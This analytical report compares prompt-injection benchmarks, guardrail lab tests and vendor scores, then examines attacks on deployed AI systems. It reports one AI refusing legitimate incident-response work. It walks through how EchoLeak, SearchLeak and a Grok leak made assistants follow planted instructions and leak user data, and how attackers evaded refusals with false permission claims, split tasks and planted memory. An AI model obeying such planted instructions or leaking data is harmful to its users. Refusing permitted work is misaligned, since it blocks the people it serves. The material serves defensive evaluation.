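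Even on a shared benchmark, models can face different conditions. Anthropic tested its own models without their specific protections against prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran as publicly offered and may have had extra safeguards. If anything, this difference puts Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. A model that people attacked during the contest usually does worse on the resulting benchmark, which contains attacks tailored to it, so Anthropic left such models out of its later comparison.

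### Why developers' own figures can't be compared

Results are even harder to compare without a shared benchmark. In 2026, VentureBeat reviewed what four developers had published about prompt injection and found that no two used the same measure.

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, plus three other uses | Adaptive attacks by professional red-teamers | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
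| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with connectors, which link it to other services | Attacks already known to OpenAI | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google | No published test of injection for Gemini 3 | None | No figure |
| Meta | Two of its guardrails together | The public benchmark AgentDojo | Success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used known attacks on one type of connection, while Anthropic used attackers who adapted to a model that was reading web pages. Converting OpenAI's 0.963 into a failure rate of 3.7% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was about eight times safer than Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Meta's figures measure guardrails on a public benchmark, so they are of little use for judging any particular assistant. Google gave no figure, so its model could be very good or very bad.

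Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a coding test, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A company planning to use the model to click through web forms could not have relied on the coding result to judge its risk.

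Two tests of the same three models can rank them in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for planted attacks in August 2026. Sol was the weakest, with 3.77% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Anthropic's card from the previous month, Sol was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The attacks, scenarios and counting rules all differed, so both companies could be right. Each set of tests seems to have found weaknesses that the other missed.

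The safeguards behind Opus 4.8's figure of 0.5% came with Anthropic's own browser products. According to VentureBeat, a company that connected to the model directly through the programming interface didn't get them, so its developers would have started from something closer to the 31.5%. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor which of its published figures applies to the version on sale, in the setting where the buyer will use it.

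### What it costs to break a defence

Another approach is to measure how much effort an attack takes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. This standard excludes lucky single successes, which give a buyer little basis for predicting how the next attack will go.

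The cost of finding a successful attack varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four tested, an attack that worked in every field cost $58 to find, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Testers found no such attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A price is easier to use than a success rate, because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker might gain. A defence that costs $58 to break may deter someone who is just curious, but it won't protect a payment system. However, the price depends on the testers' tools and skill, and it can fall suddenly if someone publishes a better method. When nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the money spent gives only a minimum price for finding one. Contest prizes are an even rougher guide. Gray Swan's late-2025 contest paid less than $5 per successful attack, but most participants were in effect working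 for nothing.

Some defences have become harder to break. In 2025, the attacks that Gray Swan selected from its spring contest broke most models in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on this benchmark of selected attacks because its models had resisted almost all of them for several releases. The security expert Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The benchmark results support his claim of progress, though the impossibility proofs are narrower than his general claim suggests.

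A better attacker can undo much of this progress. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which combines search, learning from results and ideas from human testers. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The existing version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and not a forecast, because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which a real attacker could rarely do.

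Anthropic repeated the test with its probes switched on. These guardrails inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21%, so it needed about five times as many attempts for each success. The attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

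## Independent laboratory tests of commercial products

Contests and developers' own tests mostly measure AI models, while vendors' benchmarks come from companies with a product in the ranking. A buyer choosing between guardrails would rather have an outsider install several products as customers receive them and attack each one in the same way. Laboratories already do this for ordinary network firewalls. For its *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report*, SecureIQLab ran 12 cloud firewalls on identical rented servers and sent each the same 4,500 or so attacks. The best and worst scores differed by more than 50 percentage points. The scoring was also the same for every product, so most of the gap must come from the products and their settings.

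An outside laboratory can also send every product the same harmless requests and let vendors point out mistakes before it publishes. In spring 2026, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, both in Austin, Texas, published plans to test guardrails. Neither appears to have released comparative results by early December.

### SecureIQLab's test plan

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (4 March 2026) lists 32 scenarios. Eight cover what users send to an AI system, 13 what the model sends back, and three the documents it retrieves. The other eight contain only harmless requests, to measure false positives.

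The laboratory planned to install each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, switch on every relevant protection and add no custom rules. Vendors could comment on the configuration before the main tests began. This avoids a weakness of vendor-run comparisons, in which the seller chooses its rivals' settings. Results from default settings are useful to a buyer who will never tune the product, but they may understate the performance of a product that improves a lot with tuning.

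Scripts run most of the attacks, several times each, and human testers add their own. The human testers could make the test adaptive, but the plan doesn't set a number of attempts or hours for each product, or specify how much the testers will know about the guardrail's design.

The harmless requests are meant to resemble attacks. One scenario uses security training material that discusses prompt injection, another a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, and a third a long document, such as a contract, that a user wants summarised. A guardrail will probably block more of these than of ordinary requests, so the results should be better for comparing products than for predicting how often a product will interrupt work. The plan doesn't give the number of requests, which also matters. If the laboratory sent ten in each scenario and a product blocked none of the 80, its false positive rate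 on such requests could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

Only five of the 24 attack scenarios have prompt injection in their titles. Others cover floods of requests, invented academic citations and unsafe database commands. One checks whether database queries written by the model are "safely parameterized", which is normally the job of the application's programmers. A product that is good at limiting traffic but mediocre at detecting injections could therefore get a high overall score.

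The plan also excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents. Its diagram puts the guardrail on the path to and from the model, where it can inspect the user's request, the retrieved documents and the model's response. Only one scenario covers manipulated output that makes a plugin take an unsafe action. For the company assistant, the test would cover checks on the supplier's contract before it reaches the model, but the buyer would learn little about checks on outgoing email.

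SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including ones from Google, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, which owns Lakera. The list does not include Amazon's or Microsoft's guardrails, which appeared in all three vendor comparisons described earlier.

### A score of 78.75 can mean 72 attacks blocked or 100

SecureIQLab gives credit for blocking an attack and also for logging it, which lets a security team investigate. The table applies SecureIQLab's scale to 100 invented attacks, all weighted equally.

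| What the product did | Credit per attack | Attacks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked and logged it | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| Blocked it without logging it | 75% | 20 | 15 |
| Logged it but let it through | 25% | 15 | 3.75 |
| Neither blocked nor logged it | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78.75 |

The product scores 78.75% although it blocked 80 attacks and let 20 through. Another product could get exactly the same score by blocking all 100 attacks and logging only 15 of them:

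15 × 1 + 85 × 0.75 = 78.75

A third could block and log 72, log 27 more that it let through and miss one entirely:

72 × 1 + 27 × 0.25 = 78.75

Ranking products by this score can also favour the one that lets more attacks through. A guardrail that blocked 75 attacks and logged all 100 would score 81.25%, ahead of the one in the table, even though it let through 25 attacks and the one in the table let through 20. That ranking might suit a company whose security team reads the logs promptly. It makes less sense for an assistant that sends email, because logging an attack doesn't bring back a contract already sent to a stranger. Buyers should look for the number of attacks blocked, which can't be seen from the combined score.

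Real scores will be harder to interpret because SecureIQLab intends to weight results by risk and relevance to businesses, but its plan doesn't give the weights. If the five attacks that the product neither blocked nor logged counted three times as much as the others, its score would fall from 78.75% to 71.6%. The plan also has no corresponding scale for harmless requests, so it is unclear how much blocking them would lower a product's score.

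### Disputes, withdrawals and the missing results

Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results. SecureIQLab will run limited retests if it confirms a configuration error, and it promises to apply any change in scoring to every product. This protects vendors from a careless installation, but the corrections will tend to raise scores, because a vendor with a surprisingly high score has little reason to look for the laboratory's mistakes or report them. Publishing the number of disputes and retests for each product would let readers judge how much this affected the scores.

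A vendor can ask to withdraw its product on three grounds: the product is outside the test's scope, it isn't yet on general sale, or publication wouldn't serve the public interest. SecureIQLab decides whether to grant the request. A vendor can ask at any time until the dispute phase ends, even after seeing its score. If SecureIQLab agrees at that stage, the report will list the product as "Tested, not published". This is better than leaving the product out silently, because buyers can ask the vendor what happened.

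The plan follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include security vendors and testers. Under the standard, SecureIQLab agrees to announce the test publicly, treat all products equally, and disclose its funding and any important conflicts of interest. These rules govern the laboratory's conduct, so a laboratory could follow all of them and still use weak attacks.

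In SecureIQLab's announcement, John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, praised the cloud firewall comparison because "every detail of this methodology is published". The AI plan, however, omits the weights, and readers must contact the laboratory for details of the scenarios.

AMTSO's public register entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date for the comparative report. The plan allowed for delays caused by vendors' availability or the need to fix flaws before disclosing them. More than four months after that date, the report does not appear to have been published, and the reason isn't public.

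### NSS Labs keeps its test cases from vendors

NSS Labs (2026) announced the second plan on 28 April. Its method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, tool use and the product's effect on speed. The laboratory describes hundreds of thousands of attack variations and doesn't give vendors full knowledge of the test cases in advance. Vendors therefore can't easily train a classifier on the test or choose a threshold to fit it, as they can with public datasets.

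Secrecy doesn't make a test adaptive, though. If the laboratory writes 200,000 attacks in advance and sends each one once, the test is static, even if no vendor has seen the list. The announcement calls the testing "adversarial" but explains the term only by the secrecy of the test cases. It doesn't specify whether or how much testers can revise an attack after a product blocks it.

NSS Labs also tests each product only on the features in its public documentation, because it doesn't expect any product to support everything in the method. It doesn't plan to name a single winner. Testing only documented features is fair to a vendor that sells a filter for chat messages and never claimed to check tool calls, but it makes overall percentages hard to compare. A buyer would need to check which tests NSS Labs left out for each product. Suppose one product blocks 98% of attacks in a test of chat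 messages only, while another blocks 92% in a test that also includes tool calls. The second would probably be the better choice for the company assistant, since the first doesn't inspect the email.

An earlier test shows what a useful result could look like. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (NSS Labs, June 2026) covers a cloud service that filters employees' internet traffic rather than an AI guardrail. Under recommended or default settings, the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples, or 0.4%. NSS Labs published that figure beside the detection rates, with the counts behind them. The counts let readers check the arithmetic, and one percentage doesn't match its count. The announcement gives 311 of 317 exploits blocked as 99.05%, but 311 of 317 is 98.1%, and 99.05% would require 314.

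NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* promises reports on AI products after the laboratory completes testing later in 2026. None seem to be available yet. The article also asserts, based on decades of testing, that "if there is a vulnerability, it will be exploited". A laboratory's experience is weak support for this, because its staff are paid to exploit whatever they find. Criminals choose their targets and ignore many weaknesses that a tester would be expected to try.

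### F5's score of 98.36%

One commercial guardrail does have a published laboratory score. F5 (2026), which sells network and application security, announced on 23 March that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks in a SecureIQLab test:

19,356 / 19,679 ≈ 98.36%

The other 323 attacks got through, a pass guardrail rate of 1.64%. F5's figure counts only blocked attacks, unlike the score in SecureIQLab's comparative plan, which gives partial credit for logging. F5 announced its figure before the comparative test began, so it isn't an early result from that test.

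F5 says it "engaged" SecureIQLab to carry out the assessment and had no part in designing or running it. "Engaged" normally means hired, so F5 presumably paid, though it doesn't publish a fee. SecureIQLab says that it funds the comparative test itself and that no vendor commissioned it.

F5 doesn't claim that anyone revised attacks after they were blocked. It refers to "test cases" and "attack simulations", which would fit a fixed list of attacks. SecureIQLab says its SOCx system can generate and adapt tests. In a press release carried by CIO Influence, Ahmed Garhy, the laboratory's vice-president of engineering, warned that a platform relying on static scripts "will fall behind before results are published". Nothing public shows that SecureIQLab used SOCx on F5's product. Until either company documents adaptive attacks, a buyer should treat 98.36% as a score against a fixed set of attacks.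 Such a score can't support F5's statement that its boundaries hold "regardless of how sophisticated the attack".

F5's announcements also omit the false positive rate for AI Guardrails, so the score alone doesn't show whether ordinary users could work with the product.

F5 reports a score of 99.33% for prompt injection, which it describes as user inputs that try to override the system's instructions. If the score covers only these direct attacks, it doesn't apply to a sentence planted in a supplier's contract. Planted attacks were more successful than direct ones in Gray Swan's spring contest. F5's lowest published category score is 95.7%, for unsafe outputs, but its two announcements give scores for at most six of the ten categories.

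A second SecureIQLab test put AI Guardrails behind F5's web application firewall. It used about 2,000 attacks and harmless inputs, many aimed at ordinary web software.

| | AI Guardrails alone | With F5's web firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 98.36% | 97.09%, including web attacks |
| Prompt injections blocked | 99.33% | 95% |
| Attacks on the AI blocked without AI Guardrails | No figure | 19% |
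| Published false positive rate | No figure | 6.6%, web firewall only |

Prompt injections got through 0.67% of the time in the first test and 5% of the time in the second, a rate about seven times higher. The same laboratory tested the same vendor's guardrail both times, and F5 announced both results on the same day, so the choice of attacks or the installation must have made a large difference. A buyer who saw only the 0.67% figure would trust it too much.

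Unlike the first test, the second includes a comparison without the guardrail. F5 reports that the web firewall alone stopped 19% of attacks on the AI and that adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. This is evidence that the guardrail provided most of the protection, at least against these attacks. The 6.6% false positive rate is for the web firewall, so it can't substitute for the rate missing from the first test.

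### China's first AI firewall test

A laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute has begun testing products called AI firewalls against an industry standard, T/CCIA006-2026. Huawei's HiSecEngine USG6855G passed the first round, according to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), a Chinese news report dated 30 September. The report doesn't mention a certificate.

The product is also probably not a guardrail in the sense used here. The report describes a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic and AI-generated attacks, and doesn't describe checks on prompts, retrieved documents or tool calls. Someone comparing products from several countries could easily mistake this kind of firewall for one that protects AI systems. The report also reads like publicity for Huawei and gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate, so we can conclude from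 a pass only that the product met the standard's requirements.

### Who pays for the tests, and who helps write them

Testing laboratories need income, and vendors have more reason to pay them than most buyers do. SecureIQLab says it funds its comparative test itself, but afterwards it sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing. A vendor with a poor score is unlikely to buy, so the laboratory would have many more potential customers if 15 of the 18 products did well than if three did. That gives it a financial reason to prefer an easy test, although there is no evidence that it has made this one easy.

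SecureIQLab has a closer relationship with F5. F5's *Third-party testing* lists further SecureIQLab reports on F5 equipment used with data storage systems, and F5 is one of the 18 candidates for the comparative test. According to the test plan, SecureIQLab has no known conflicts of interest in selecting vendors. Repeat business doesn't make the laboratory's scores wrong, but a buyer would want the comparative report to disclose which candidates are also its paying clients.

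A result can also look more widely confirmed than it is. F5's score of 98.36% appears both in an F5 announcement and in a guide to evaluating guardrails by the technology analyst firm KuppingerCole, but both report the same test. The guide uses the score as its worked example and takes some of its figures on attackers from F5. F5's *KuppingerCole's AI guardrail playbook* offers the guide to potential customers as a download. The guide's advice to ask for false positive rates and repeated testing is sound.

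Vendors also helped NSS Labs before it tested anything. In March it published two white papers on how to judge AI security. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reported that F5, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported the work. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) calls the papers a practitioner framework and "not a vendor pitch", and says the three companies contributed experience from large customers. That experience is valuable, since a laboratory working alone might test situations that rarely occur. But the papers treat guardrails outside the model as the core of AI security, and all three companies sell such guardrails.

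Vendors also contributed to the test method, which is separate from the white papers. NSS Labs says it worked on the method with "the major players" in the market, and it invited further comments from vendors and their customers until 15 May. Its lead partner is Keysight, which sells equipment for testing networks. Vendors who help choose the test categories can favour their own strengths even if they never see the attacks. Outsiders could check for this if NSS Labs published the vendors' comments and the changes that followed.

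### When a vendor contests its result

In February 2017 the security software company CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, a testing laboratory, from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon product. The company argued that NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly and that the test was incomplete. A judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released partial results that rated Falcon poorly.

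The following year NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring against laboratories that didn't follow AMTSO's standard. In a 2019 settlement with CrowdStrike, NSS Labs withdrew the Falcon results and admitted that it had tested the product without properly enabling its prevention features. It later dropped its claims against the other defendants. NSS Labs closed in 2020, and its founder, Vikram Phatak, now runs a new company with the same name.

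The lawsuit's complaint about the test was correct, though the suit may also have been an attempt to suppress a bad review, as an outsider in 2017 could reasonably have thought. Checking each vendor's configuration before the attacks begin, as SecureIQLab planned to do, is a much cheaper way to catch such a mistake. Vendors can also respond to a bad result by improving the product. After NSS Labs found ways around network firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, both companies issued fixes, according to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*.

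## Attacks on deployed AI systems

Researchers who test an AI system in a laboratory know how many attacks they sent and how many succeeded. Outsiders rarely know either number for attacks on systems that companies already use, so they depend on case reports. Many of these reports call an attack "real-world" when only researchers carried it out, on their own accounts. Such a demonstration doesn't show that criminals have attempted the attack, successfully or not, or that it has harmed anyone.

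### EchoLeak and other flaws in Copilot

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and company files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team at Aim Security sent a user an email containing instructions for Copilot to follow. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The user's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the user having to click anything.

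The researchers got past several Microsoft defences. A classifier for detecting prompt injections missed the email because the email's instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these was a Microsoft service that fetched content from elsewhere on request. The last two defences were ordinary code, which attackers can't persuade to ignore its rules, but the rules had gaps.

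Aim found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and had finished fixing them by 11 June, when Aim published its findings. There is no public evidence that EchoLeak harmed a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, repeats this. Neither account explains how Microsoft checked, although it runs the service and could have searched its own records once it knew what to look for. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), uses "real-world" in its subtitle, but this is accurate only in that the flaw was in a real product.

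Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim's Q&A page, however, mentions a setting that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation. That setting should have kept the attacker's email away from the model, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions about suppliers' messages.

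The security company Varonis found three more ways to steal data through Copilot, each requiring one click on a link. The table gives the dates for these cases and for a similar attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

| Case | Reported to developer | Fixed | Known malicious use | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Early 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | None | Present, bypassed |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | None | Present, gave way when the request was repeated |
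| SearchLeak | No date given | By 15 June 2026 | None | Present, acted too late |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | None | No detector described |
| Grok leak | 3 June 2026 | Not by 19 August 2026 | None | Unclear |

The dates for Reprompt come from BeyondMachines. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) adds that the attack escaped detection by the security software that companies install on employees' computers.

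A tester who reads only an AI system's finished answer could count a successful attack as blocked. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how Copilot could produce an answer containing an image with stolen data in its address. Microsoft's guardrail turned such formatting into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the request for the image, with the stolen data in it, had already gone out.

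EchoLeak, Reprompt and CoSnitch stayed open for four to eight months after the researchers found or reported them, and nobody has reported that criminals used them. This is weak evidence against the saying that every discovered vulnerability is eventually exploited, because the public learned the details only once Microsoft had a fix. Criminals would have had to find the flaws themselves, which they might have done, since separate researchers kept finding similar flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another set of Copilot flaws that a researcher reported in 2025 and Microsoft later fixed.

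### The Grok leak that stayed open all summer

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. Grok decrypts them with its tool for running code and treats the result as trustworthy. It then opens a web address that carries the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation to the attacker.

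The encrypted instructions are a meaningless string of characters to a filter that only reads text. Ball and colleagues' proof depends on a similar gap between what a filter and a model can compute, but here the key is on the page, so a filter that could run the code could read the instructions. Adversa doesn't show that Grok had an input filter for web pages, and it concedes that a weaker disguise might also have worked. It did find that no effective control stopped Grok from sending private data to an unknown address. A check on outgoing requests could have stopped the leak without reading the encrypted text.

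Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026 and followed up on 4 and 10 August. xAI acknowledged the first report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, eleven weeks after reporting it. The next day it published a description that left out the working attack text. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also found the leak still open at publication.

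The attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to Cyber Security News (2026). With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 20% to 64%. The failures came from mistakes in decryption, not from anything that blocked the attack, so a model better at running code might leak more often. No one had reported criminal use by then.

### Attempts by real attackers

At least one malware author has tried prompt injection. The Skynet malware, which came to light in June 2025, contained text telling any AI security tool that examined it to report that it found no malware. The case isn't an example of a successful attack, and the security company ReliaQuest says the trick doesn't work on updated AI models.

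Measurements of prompt injection on the public web also count attempts. In April 2026, Google's security researchers published a search of archived web pages for text aimed at AI systems. They found many pranks, attempts to influence how AI tools rank or summarise a site, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the researchers saw little sophistication in them. A scan like this can't show whether an assistant read the instructions on a page, whether a guardrail stopped them, or whether the assistant obeyed them.

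Detections by security products are closer to actual use, because someone sent the detected text to an AI system. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. Check Point infers that planted attacks are increasing, because they tend to be longer than attacks typed into a chat. That is a reasonable guess, but length alone doesn't show where a text came from.

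The share of these inputs that are real attacks is also uncertain. A false positive rate of 1% on harmless prompts would be enough to produce the May figure, and the summary of Check Point's report doesn't give the rate. A steady false positive rate couldn't explain a fivefold rise, but a change in the detector or in its customers could. If the product blocked what it detected, the figure counts attacks that failed and leaves out the successful ones that the product missed.

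### Instagram accounts taken over through a support assistant

Attackers caused harm through Meta's AI support assistant, which could help people regain access to Instagram accounts. They told the assistant they were locked out of other people's accounts, and it added an email address they chose as part of resetting the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026. That weekend, attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

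Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) says the attacks had already been going on for "the past few months". Meta announced on 1 June that it had resolved the problem, within about a day of the instructions spreading widely. This was much faster than any of the fixes for Copilot, probably because public harm is a stronger incentive than a researcher's private report.

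According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the assistant's safeguard relied on the user's location, which attackers could fake. A prompt filter would probably not have helped, because a thief's request reads exactly like one from a customer who is really locked out. Code that required confirmation through a contact address already on the account would have stopped these attackers, but it would also have turned away some customers who had lost access to that address.

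The number of victims is uncertain. Engadget found no official count, and a week later Cawley (2026), in *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI*, wrote of "tens of thousands of high profile" accounts. Reports name only a handful of high-profile accounts, so that figure seems unlikely and is best left out of any estimate of harm.

### Ray, Langflow and Flowise

The best-documented attacks on AI systems exploited ordinary flaws in the software around the model. Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many computers, didn't require a password by default, so anyone who could reach its control interface over a network could make it run code. Researchers reported this in 2023, and it received a CVE number that November. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability because the documentation told customers to run Ray only inside a protected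 network.

Many customers hadn't followed that advice. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers since at least 5 September 2023, two months before the CVE entry appeared. The attackers stole passwords and access keys and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Because the CVE entry was disputed, some scanning tools left it out of their results. Anyscale was right that a correctly installed Ray server was not exposed, but a company that had installed it wrongly might get no warning from its scanner. Ray had no built-in access token until late 2025, when one was added as an option.

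Langflow and Flowise are tools for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. At the end of March 2025, Langflow's developers fixed a flaw that let strangers run code on Langflow servers, and the security company Horizon3.ai published the details on 9 April. By 5 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as exploited. A second Langflow flaw became public on 17 March 2026, and the security company Sysdig recorded the first attacks about 20 hours later. A Flowise flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 became public in September 2025, along with a fix. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, reported the first known attacks in April 2026, about seven months later.

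Sysdig and VulnCheck saw these attacks on decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Decoys reliably show that someone exploited a flaw and roughly when, but not how many companies lost data. The seven-month delay for Flowise may also be an overestimate, since earlier attackers could have missed the decoys.

In all of these cases, the attackers sent ordinary web requests to the software and didn't need to fool a model, so guardrails that inspect prompts wouldn't have detected them. Such flaws suit criminals because a script can search the internet for exposed servers and attack them all in the same way, and a hijacked server has an obvious use. An attacker who hides a prompt injection in a supplier's contract, by contrast, has to wait for the right assistant to read it. This difference may partly explain why there are more confirmed attacks on AI software than confirmed thefts by prompt injection.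 These cases don't show what share of flaws criminals exploit, since they became well known because criminals exploited the flaws involved.

### What attackers typed: the Talos logs

Case reports usually show the result of an attack but not the failed attempts before it. A study published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, came closer to showing those attempts. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep a record of the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and Talos collected such records from attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

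Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission or own the target, and the model complied. It found no elaborate disguises. One operator said he was testing the defences of his home network and got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 television devices belonging to other people. Another wanted to send bulk email to addresses from unrelated sources. The model called the plan close to phishing but dropped the objection when he said the recipients were former users of his own site. A third called his work a hacking competition, and the assistant took more than 4,200 actions for him, many of them against live camera services.

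The models also refused some requests. The model that built the traffic tool later resisted improving it, though by then the basic version already worked. Another assistant agreed to attack passwords when the user claimed to own the server, but declined to run a more dangerous exploit without written authorisation. One attacker met so much resistance that he switched to a model without safety training. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes logs from a separate campaign in which Codex refused several requests, including one to scan live targets without permission.

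Talos presents about ten cases but doesn't give the total number of logs, attackers or requests, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the study. In the case with the clearest count of victims, a French-speaking attacker collected data from 54 targets, but Talos recovered no conversation, so we don't know what he told the model. Some people in the logs seem to have been legitimate researchers whose claims of permission were true.

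The sample consists of people careless enough to leave their logs in public, so more careful attackers, who may use better techniques, are less likely to appear in it. Even in this sample, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus had planned how to avoid refusals. They divided each break-in among more than a dozen agents, so that no single agent received a task that looked like an attack, and described the tasks in neutral words. Talos found almost no refusals in that case. The study is therefore evidence that simple methods often work, but not that most attackers use only simple methods.

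Talos uses "guardrails" to mean the models' own refusals. These attackers were running the assistants on their own machines, so their prompts would never have passed through a guardrail that a company had bought for its own assistant. The result is still relevant to a company whose assistant takes requests from strangers, as the takeovers at Meta show, because in both cases the system accepted a claim it had no way to check.

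These findings suggest a gap in tests designed only around skilled attackers. Suppose an expert can get past either of two guardrails within 500 attempts, but one lets through 40% of plain, false claims of permission on the first try and the other lets through 2%. A report that gives only the result after 500 attempts would make them look equal, although the second would turn away far more of the people in Talos's logs. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent also showed that an adaptive attack doesn't necessarily cover the simple cases. Tests with skilled attackers are still needed, because an expert can sell a working method to people with no skill, but testers should report results for plain requests separately.

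Testing single prompts would also miss attacks like those of Hephaestus, in which each request looks harmless by itself. Some attackers write a claim that they have permission into the assistant's saved memory or settings, where it affects every later session. Check Point describes planted configuration files as the longest-lasting way to get around a model's safeguards. Testers have to follow a whole task over several sessions to catch either method.

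Making models refuse more often would make defenders' work harder. A Cisco Talos newsletter reports that when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was breached in July 2026, the company's main AI model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the response. A request to investigate a break-in can contain much the same material as a request to carry one out. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because security researchers need this help for their work. A company that can verify its users' identities outside the conversation has better information than a model that has only what users tell it.

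### Why case reports give a distorted picture

Victims may not notice an attack. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the stolen data left in a request that looked like any other web page fetch by Copilot, and the user saw nothing wrong. Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals used the flaw, but by its own account, such attacks would have left little evidence. If each of 100 victims independently had a 1% chance of noticing, there would be about a 37% chance that none did. "No known exploitation" is stronger evidence that a flaw wasn't exploited when the developer has searched complete logs for the attack's specific pattern. The developers in these cases haven't published such a search.

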